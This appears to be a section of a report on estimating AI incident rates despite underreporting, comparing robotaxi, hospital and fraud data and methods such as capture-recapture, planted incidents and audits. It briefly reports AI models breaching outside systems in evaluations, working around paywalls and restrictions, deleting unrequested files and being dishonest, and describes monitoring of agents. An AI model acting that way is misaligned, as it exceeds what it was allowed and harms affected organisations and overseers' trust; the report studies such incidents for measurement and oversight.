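Robotaxi crash rates are more informative when compared with rates for human drivers, but human drivers don't report every crash either. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019* (Blincoe et al., 2023), a study for NHTSA, estimates that police records miss about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. Among these crashes, the more severe ones are clearly more likely to be reported, because ambulances, insurance claims and badly damaged cars make them hard to keep private.

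Waymo's researchers therefore raise the human rate of injury crashes to allow for those that police never recorded, in studies such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2024). Suppose police records show two injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, and a robotaxi fleet has 1.5. Without an adjustment, the fleet's rate is 25% lower. If police records include only 68% of human injury crashes, the human rate is 2 / 0.68, or about 2.9, and the fleet's rate is 49% lower.

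The adjustment is reasonable, but it can account for much of the apparent benefit. For the same fleet, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be 40% if police missed 20% of such crashes in the cities where the robotaxis drive, and 59% if they missed 45%. A national average may not fit a particular city, and it gives little indication of whether the unrecorded injuries were as bad as the recorded ones. Comparisons of very serious crashes need less adjustment, but such crashes are rare, so chance has a larger effect on the result.

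Most other uses of AI have no such benchmark. Santoro says this of medicine, where even a well-measured rate of harm per AI-assisted decision would not show that AI caused the harm. Showing that would require a controlled comparison with care given without AI.

### Do more reports mean less safety?

If safer organisations also report a larger share of their incidents, a high count could be a good sign. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) describes this possibility in a study of drug errors in eight hospital units. Edmondson expected units with better leadership and teamwork to have fewer errors, but the investigators found more in those units. A researcher who didn't know the error rates then observed the units and found that staff talked about mistakes more openly where the detected rates were higher.

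The likely explanation is that nurses in well-led units were less afraid to reveal errors. The investigators searched patient charts but also talked to staff, so even a count made by outsiders depended partly on how willing staff were to speak. But the study covered only eight units and had no measure of the true error rate, so some of the well-led units may really have made more mistakes.

In a much larger study, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) found that report counts were almost useless for ranking hospitals. They used the English health service's national reporting system to compare reports per 100 admissions at 148 hospital trusts in 2011 with other signs of quality. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was −0.01 with death rates, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and 0.09 with patient satisfaction,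 neither distinguishable from zero.

This would be expected if safer trusts also report a larger share of their incidents, because the two differences would roughly cancel out. Low reporting overall could also hide a real relationship. Howell and colleagues cite an earlier review of patient records, which found that the reporting system picked up only about 5% of the errors that harmed patients.

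The staff survey gives more direct evidence that the counts reflect willingness to report. Trusts where more staff had recently seen an incident did not file significantly more reports (correlation 0.09). Trusts did file more where staff said their employer encouraged reporting (0.26), and fewer where staff said it punished those involved (−0.18). These correlations are weak, so most of the variation between trusts has some other explanation.

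Howell and colleagues also state that trusts with more reports faced fewer legal claims, but the correlation in their results was not statistically significant. They found that doctors were more likely than other staff to report deaths, but only 16% of the reports identify what kind of staff member filed them, and those reports may not be typical.

Trends in the English data are also hard to interpret. Acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports from 2003 to 2005 and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013. Harm to patients almost certainly did not grow that much, so most of the increase must have come from hospitals joining the system and using it more.

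Toffel and Short (2011) had a better way to check whether companies that report are safer, because environmental inspectors visit factories whether or not they report anything. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* studied US companies that had voluntarily disclosed violations to the Environmental Protection Agency, which reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. The companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better and improved their environmental performance. Regulators had also shifted inspections away from these companies, which appears to have been justified.

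That is evidence that the companies improved after disclosing violations, not that they had fewer to begin with. When they disclosed, they also promised to fix the problem, and a regulator could check whether they had. A company that publishes an incident on its blog, with no such promise or regulator, may not improve in the same way.

### Which findings carry over to AI developers?

| Reports | Checked against | Share missed | Were severe cases reported more often? |
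|---|---|---|---|
| Drug side effects | Researchers' own data collection | 94% (median) | Yes in some general practice studies; not clearly in hospitals |
| Hospital harm, 2004 | Patient records | 99% | Too few reports to tell |
| Hospital harm, 2008 | Patient records | 86% | No clear difference |
| Cyberattacks | Discovery by outsiders | Unknown | Companies left out severe and trivial ones |
| Human crashes with injury | Estimates that include unreported crashes | 32% | Yes, compared with crashes that only damaged property |

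The percentages can't be applied to AI because they depend on what counts as harm, who has to report it and how hard the checkers looked, and all three would be different at an AI developer. For example, multiplying a developer's reports by 17 because doctors report 6% of side effects would be a guess.

The method used in hospitals can also be applied to AI agents. A developer that keeps logs of its agents could take a random sample of logged runs and search it for triggers, such as an agent deleting files it was not asked to touch or a user restoring a backup. Human reviewers would then decide which of the flagged runs were incidents and check whether anyone had reported them. This would give the developer an estimate of its own reporting rate, at least for failures that leave a trace in the logs. The review would miss harm that happens later and elsewhere, just as hospital records miss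 complications that appear after a patient goes home.

People are likely to have trouble recognizing AI incidents too. Nurses stopped thinking of catheter infections as incidents because they saw so many, and engineers who see an agent ignore instructions every day could come to regard it as normal. The hospital results suggest that a short list of events to report, with training, works better than a general request to report harm, although the list would skew the data towards the events on it.

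The comparison with crash reporting works best for developers that run their models on their own servers. Like a robotaxi operator, they can see how much people use the system and can find incidents in their records. A developer whose model anyone can download is more like a carmaker whose cars send back no data.

Howell and colleagues could compare report counts with death rates across 148 hospital trusts. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, and outsiders can't observe an equivalent of a death rate for each of them. If report counts failed to identify the safer hospitals, there is little reason to trust them to identify the safer AI companies.

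The direction of the bias differs across these fields, so an analyst can't assume it from another field either. It seems to depend on what the reporter stands to lose and who else can see the event. A serious road crash attracts police and insurers, while a company under cyberattack may be able to keep even a serious breach quiet for months. In hospitals, where staff mostly failed to recognise harm, severity made little difference to whether it was reported.

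Before the public learns of an AI incident, an employee may have to report it internally, as in a hospital, and the company may then have to decide whether to publish it, as with a cyberattack. If employees report 14% of incidents regardless of severity, and the company publishes 80% of the minor ones and 20% of the severe ones, the public learns of about 11% of minor incidents and 3% of severe ones. If the severe incidents harm outsiders who complain publicly, the company may have to acknowledge nearly all of those it knows about, and the bias toward minor incidents could disappear or reverse.

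## How can a failure rate be estimated when reporting is not random?

Suppose customers ran a developer's agent a million times last year, and 12 of those runs led to incident reports. The failure rate also depends on the number of unreported failures, which the 12 reports don't include. An analyst can assume a range for the probability that a failure is reported and see how much the estimated rate changes, or look for outside evidence of unreported failures.

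### What the reports alone can show

Manski bounds, named after the economist Charles Manski, are the lowest and highest values an estimate could take, found by assuming that the missing outcomes were all as good or all as bad as possible. The failure rate is 12 per million if none of the 999,988 silent runs had an incident, and a million per million if all of them did. The upper bound is implausible, but ruling out even 10,000 per million requires an assumption or some evidence, and an analyst who starts from the bounds has to state it.

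The floor of 12 assumes that every report is genuine. If users mistakenly reported one clean run in every 100,000, those mistakes would account for about ten of the 12 reports. Dai and colleagues derive a lower bound on harm to a group that allows for false reports. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a system's users but 15% of the people who report harm. If its unharmed members report as often as the average user and its harmed members report twice as often, the system must have harmed at least half the group. If the harmed members report six times as often, the minimum drops to 10% of the group. The bound therefore depends heavily on reporting rates, which can't be determined from the reports.

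Non-random reporting also affects comparisons between systems. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes testing whether failures are more likely to cause harm when an AI system acts with less human oversight. It suggests using Manski bounds to allow for incidents missing from databases, but leaves the calculation to future work.

Those bounds could be wide. Suppose, as an invented example, that a million runs of highly automated agents led to 30 reports of harm, and a million runs of closely supervised agents led to ten. If the reporting probability for each type could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, the highly automated agents caused between 60 and 300 incidents and the supervised ones between 20 and 100. The highly automated agents could therefore have caused 15 times as many incidents as the supervised ones, or 40% fewer.

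Srivastava and Sah also suggest calculating an E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both automation and harm to explain the whole difference. For an observed ratio R, the formula is R + √(R × (R − 1)). A ratio of 3 gives an E-value of about 5.4, so the factor would need strong links to both. Unequal reporting could explain the difference much more easily. If people were three times as likely to report harm from a highly automated agent as from a less automated one, that alone would produce the ratio.

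### Assuming a range for the reporting probability

A sensitivity analysis recalculates the failure rate under different assumptions. If the developer's customers report between 5% and 50% of incidents, the 12 reports imply between 24 and 240 incidents per million runs. Chance widens that range to roughly 12 to 420, because an agent that averages anywhere from about six to 21 reports a year could plausibly have 12 in one year.

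A range that wide can still support a decision. Suppose the developer would suspend the agent if it caused more than 100 incidents per million runs. Twelve reports imply 100 incidents if 12% of incidents are reported, so the developer only needs to know whether the reporting probability is above or below 12%.

Picking one "best estimate" from the range is harder to justify. If every reporting probability from 5% to 50% is equally likely, the middle value is 27.5%, which gives 44 incidents per million. If the probability is as likely to be between 5% and 10% as between 10% and 20%, and so on up the scale, the middle value is about 16%, which gives 76 incidents per million. Neither assumption is obviously better, so publishing the range is more informative.

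One of the two standard ways to build an assumption about missing data into a model is to use a selection model, which describes how an outcome affects the chance of seeing it. Suppose 10 of the 12 reports concern minor incidents and two concern severe ones. An analyst who assumes that customers report 10% of minor incidents and 40% of severe ones would estimate 100 minor incidents and five severe ones. If customers reported only 5% of severe incidents, perhaps because their lawyers objected, the estimate for severe incidents would rise from five to 40.

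Some selection models seem to estimate these percentages from the reports themselves. The analyst assumes that the costs of all incidents follow a particular curve. If the reports include fewer cheap incidents than the curve predicts, the model counts the missing ones as unreported. But cheap incidents may be less common than the curve implies, and the analyst can't tell from the reports which explanation is right.

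A pattern-mixture model assumes a failure rate for the silent runs. If 108 silent runs had incidents, the total is 120, so customers reported 10%. In this simple case, the two models state the same assumption in different ways. However, an engineer who reads logs can probably estimate the number of incidents in a million silent runs more easily than the share of incidents that customers report. An audit can also check the first estimate directly.

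### Comparing two lists

Analysts can estimate how many incidents are missing from two lists by counting how many appear on both. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose one list has 40 incidents, another has 30, and ten appear on both. The first list then contains a third of the incidents on the second. If it also contains a third of all incidents, the total is 40 × 3 = 120. The lists contain 60 different incidents between them, so another 60 would be on neither.

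With only ten matches, chance alone gives the estimate a range of roughly 70 to 160. Matching errors also affect the estimate, which would double from 120 to 240 if the analyst missed five of the ten matches because the lists described the incidents differently.

The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. This is doubtful for the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, which Mengesha and colleagues think draw on substantially overlapping sources. Suppose 120 incidents were interesting enough for journalists to cover and another 500 were not. Two news-based lists of 40 and 30 incidents with ten matches would give an estimate of 120 rather than 620, because the other 500 could not appear on either list. Being on one list can also make an incident less likely to be on the other. If one list covered mostly English-language news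 and the other mostly Chinese-language news, there would be few matches and the estimate would be too high.

Lists compiled in different ways are more useful. Suppose the developer has a monitor that scans the same million runs and finds 20 confirmed incidents, four of which customers had also reported. If customers reported the same 20% of all incidents, their 12 reports imply 60 incidents per million runs. This is probably still too low, because dramatic failures are easier for both the monitor and customers to detect. With a third list, such as insurance claims, an analyst could test whether some pairs of lists overlap more than they would if they were independent. The estimate would still miss incidents that none of the three methods could detect.

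### Repeat reports and delays

When several people can see the same incident, the number of repeat reports shows how readily people report it. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) applied this idea to problems that residents reported to city authorities in New York and Chicago, such as damaged trees and open fire hydrants.

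A city doesn't know when a tree fell, so it can't measure how long the first report took. But after that report, it can count how many more arrive before an inspector comes. Dividing that count by the number of days between the first report and the inspection gives a daily reporting rate, λ. If people report independently and at a steady rate, the average wait for a first report is 1/λ days, and the chance that nobody reports a problem that lasts T days is e^(−λT).

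Liu and colleagues found large differences in how quickly people reported similar problems. They estimated that the first report of a hazardous tree would take an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For less serious problems with roots and pavements, the averages were 111 and 221 days. They also checked their method against storm damage, whose timing was roughly known.

Suppose the 12 reported incidents in the running example stayed visible for a combined 200 days after their first reports, and four repeat reports arrived in that time. The reporting rate is 0.02 per incident per day. If an incident typically stays visible for 30 days, the chance that at least one person reports it is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%, so there were about 27 incidents in total.

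This could work for an agent that damages a public website or a widely used software library. It would not work for a chatbot's private conversation with one user, because nobody else could report it. Liu and colleagues exclude private problems such as bed bugs in a flat for similar reasons. Publicity can also bias the estimate. If a viral post about one failure prompts dozens of people to report it, the reporting rate will look too high and the estimate of hidden incidents will be too low.

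Reporting delays also allow a simpler correction for recent months. Suppose 40% of the reports about older incidents arrived within two months. If incidents from a month that ended two months ago have produced four reports so far, there should be about ten in total. This adjusts for late reports but not for incidents that nobody will ever report, and it overcorrects if people have started to report faster.

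### Sudden rises in detection

In 2002, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed and its clients had to find new auditors, whether or not they had committed fraud. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2024) used this forced change to estimate how much fraud normally goes undetected. The former clients came under much closer scrutiny than other companies. If they had been no more likely than other companies to commit fraud beforehand, the extra frauds found among them indicate how many go undetected elsewhere. The researchers concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. The true share could be lower, since the closer scrutiny probably missed some frauds too.

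A developer could also estimate how many incidents go unreported by re-examining past runs with a better monitor. If the monitor finds 60 incidents in the million runs that produced 12 reports, customers reported at most 20% of incidents, and a smaller share if the monitor missed any.

The reviews of old transcripts that followed the Hugging Face break-in are the closest AI equivalent. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that involved six of 141,006 test runs, or about 43 runs per million. Nobody had reported any of them before the review, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions, so a rate based on outside reports would have been zero. But the rate of 43 per million is a poor guide to ordinary use, because Anthropic had told the models to hack a target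 and had switched off its usual safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic later discovered that the review had also left out a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and found a fourth incident there. It then ran a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts and found the same four breaches.

Treating the earlier searches and the wider scan as two lists would give a capture-recapture estimate of 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, which suggests that nothing is missing. But both searches looked for signs of internet access in transcripts from one company, so they may have missed the same cases. The estimate also leaves out other kinds of failure, such as the paywall workarounds in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

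Better detection also makes it harder to compare one year with the next. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company previously monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. It has since added a system that blocks suspicious actions in real time and extended its monitoring to most internal use of agents. Its incident counts could therefore rise even if its models behave no worse. A developer could adjust for this by running its old and new monitors on the same transcripts for a few months and comparing how many incidents each finds.

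### Planted incidents

A developer can measure the reporting probability more directly by staging incidents and counting how many people report them. Airports do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff check.

Suppose the developer secretly stages 50 harmless incidents, such as an agent deleting a copy of a database, and 15 lead to reports. The reporting probability is then about 30%, so the 12 real reports imply 40 incidents per million runs. Allowing for chance in both counts gives a range of roughly 20 to 80. That is much narrower than the range of 24 to 240 from assumptions alone, which didn't allow for chance.

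The estimate depends on how well the staged incidents represent real ones. If they are easier to notice, the reporting probability will look too high and the failure rate too low. Developers also can't stage kinds of failure they haven't thought of. Staff may become more alert if they know that tests are under way, which is good for safety but makes the measured probability unrepresentative of normal months.

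Planted incidents also test only some of the steps between an incident and a public report. A developer can find out whether its monitor and staff notice a staged failure, but not whether its managers would publish a real one, because the managers know which incidents are staged.

### Random audits

An audit of randomly chosen silent runs doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. But incidents are rare, which makes their rate hard to estimate this way. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 silent runs and find no incidents. If the true rate were 1,500 incidents per million runs, they would still have a 5% chance of finding none, so the audit rules out only higher rates. If the true rate were 120 per million, about four in five such audits would find nothing.

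When an audit finds no incidents, the highest plausible incident rate is close to three divided by the number of runs reviewed. Reviewers would have to read 12,500 runs without finding an incident to lower that limit to 240 per million, and 125,000 runs to lower it to 24 per million.

Developers can save effort by reviewing a larger share of the suspicious runs than of the rest. Suppose 10,000 of the silent runs contain warning signs, such as a user restoring a backup. Reviewers read 1,000 of these and find five incidents, which implies about 50 in all 10,000. They also read 2,000 of the remaining runs, which number roughly 990,000, and find none. The estimate for the whole million rises from the 12 reported incidents to about 62, but the upper bound hardly changes, because 2,000 clean runs are still consistent with nearly 1,500 incidents among the runs with no warning signs.

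AI reviewers make much larger audits practical. In Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts, an initial filter picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. To estimate how many incidents the filter missed, someone would have to check a random sample of the other 472 million.

Reviewers also make mistakes. An AI reviewer that wrongly flags one clean run in 10,000 would produce about 100 false alarms per million clean runs, possibly more than the number of real incidents, so people need to check what it flags. But Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. Auditors could plant a few incidents in each audit to estimate how many real ones the reviewers are likely to miss.

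An audit also needs good records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and give investigators access on request. These records are meant to help explain why a known incident happened, but auditors would need many of them to establish whether one happened at all. The paper notes that an agent may not see every error message its code produces. A transcript of what the agent saw could therefore show no sign of a failure that the tool's own log records.

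### Rates from developers' own monitoring

Some developers publish failure rates from their own monitoring, which have a denominator that incident databases lack. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that the company's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from a model), or 100 per million, and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%, or two per million.

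These figures can't be compared directly with incidents per million runs, because an agent may produce many completions in one run. If each run had 100 completions and the behaviour occurred independently in 0.01% of them, it would affect about 1% of runs, or 10,000 per million. But most of these cases probably did no harm, so they wouldn't all count as incidents.

The rates also cover only what the monitoring caught. According to a correction in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company had red-teamed (tried to defeat, to find weaknesses) one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. If a developer published the share of planted incidents that its full system caught, readers could adjust the rates. For example, if the system caught half of them, the estimated true rate would be about twice the published one.

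### Do stable biases cancel out?

Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to totals, assuming that reporting biases are stable. Their chatbot study allows a rough test of that assumption because it includes both counts of matching database entries and an estimate of harmful conversations about suicide or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
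| AI Incident Database, all matches | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases only | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| OECD monitor, all matches | 8 | 77 | 9.6-fold |
| OECD monitor, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |

If the chance of a harmful conversation reaching a database had stayed constant, every count should have grown about 1.7-fold, but all of them grew faster. Individual cases in the AI Incident Database rose from two to six, and a rise at least that lopsided would occur by luck more than one time in three. The jump from eight to 77 is too large to be luck, but many of the 77 entries are duplicates or general stories about chatbots. Without those, only three cases remain, in which four people came to harm.

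Of the 12 matches in the AI Incident Database, only six describe individual people. Three report safety tests in which researchers got a chatbot to give harmful answers, and three are general accounts, including one based on OpenAI's own statement about suicidal users. The software that counted harms put the 2025 total between 10,014 and 110,025, almost all of it from two of the general accounts. Taken at face value, that total would mean harm had grown at least 5,000-fold.

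So the biases in the databases appear to have changed over time, and a trend estimated from the databases would have been badly wrong. Mengesha and colleagues use the databases only as a lower bound, and a bound of 12 cases has practically no effect on an estimate of 4 million.

Their main estimate relies on other figures that might also be biased. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this rate to all major chatbots in 2024 and 2025. They also used OpenAI's test results to estimate that its chatbot responded badly in about 60% of such conversations through July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These figures imply that chatbots responded badly in about 60% of such conversations in 2024 and a third in 2025.

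Some errors in those figures would cancel when the two years are compared. OpenAI tested its models on especially challenging conversations, so the 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. If ordinary conversations went badly half as often as the tested ones in both years, the rates would be 30% and 17%. The estimated number of harmful conversations in 2025 would be 2 million instead of 4 million, but the rate would still have fallen by nearly half.

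Other errors would not cancel. OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, so the estimates increasingly depend on assuming that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. Suppose those chatbots handled a third of the conversations in 2025 and still responded badly 60% of the time. The overall rate of bad responses would then be about 42%, a fall of 30% instead of nearly half. Chatbots would still have become safer per conversation in this case, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

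### An index for insurers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares growth in AI incidents with growth in AI use from 2023 to 2025. Its incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and separate disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic about issues such as harmful content and banned accounts. Its usage index combines the numbers of users, messages and tokens (the small units of text that models process) with business spending on AI models, giving spending double weight. By 2025, the incident index was 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index was 19.3 times its 2023 level, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

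The researchers tested whether the result depended on any particular source. When they left out any one series, the ratio still fell by 69% to 89%. They also left out pairs of series, and the ratio fell clearly in 44 of 45 combinations altogether. In the exception, the only series left on the incident side was the company disclosures, which had little data for 2023.

That analysis tests sensitivity to the choice of data, not to the reporting probability. If reporting became less likely across all the sources, leaving out one or two would not reveal it. For the failure rate to have stayed the same, the reporting probability would have had to fall by about 80%, for example from 25% to 5%. That is a large drop for two years, but the researchers suspect that underreporting to the AI Incident Database is growing, so part of the 80% fall could be a fall in reporting.

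Spending and token counts may also exaggerate the growth in opportunities for harm. Newer models, for example, can use many more tokens on one task. The researchers also compared figures within one company, which avoids some of these problems. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's content moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only 12.5%. By comparison, an 80% fall over two years is equivalent to about 56% a year. The OpenAI figure could understate the improvement, because a company that invests more in detection will find more violations.

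The evidence suggests that incidents grew more slowly than use, but an insurer shouldn't cut its prices by 80% on that basis. The index also weights every incident equally, so it can't show whether the average loss per incident rose.

### Choosing between the methods

These methods are more useful together because each can expose errors in another. In the running example, the planted incidents gave an estimated failure rate of about 40 per million. Suppose the developer then audited 100,000 silent runs and found 30 incidents, or 300 per million. Most likely, the planted incidents were much easier to notice than real ones, and customers had reported about 4% of real incidents instead of 30%.

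In the table, "too low" means that the method underestimates the failure rate.

| Method | Data needed | Key assumption | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manski bounds | Reports and exposure | Reports are genuine and free of duplicates | Floor much too low, ceiling much too high |
| Sensitivity analysis | Reports, exposure and a range for the reporting probability | The true probability is within the range | Too low if people report less than the analyst thinks |
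| Selection model | Reports with details such as severity | The analyst knows how severity affects reporting | Either; too low if people hide more severe incidents than assumed |
| Pattern-mixture model | Reports, exposure and a failure rate for silent runs | The assumed rate for silent runs is right | Either |
| Capture-recapture | Two lists with matched incidents | The lists are independent | Too low if they share sources, too high if the analyst misses matches |
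| Repeat reports | Dates of all reports about each incident | People report independently | Too low if publicity prompts repeat reports |
| Sudden rise in detection | Counts from before and after, or from comparable groups | The underlying failure rate is the same | Too low if the new search also misses incidents |
| Planted incidents | Staged incidents and the reports they produce | Staged incidents are as noticeable as real ones | Too low if they are easier to notice |
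| Random audit | Complete logs and a random sample | Reviewers recognise incidents in the logs | Too low if harm leaves no trace; very uncertain if incidents are rare |
| Trend or index | The same measures in each period | The reporting probability is constant | Too favourable if reporting falls, too unfavourable if it rises |
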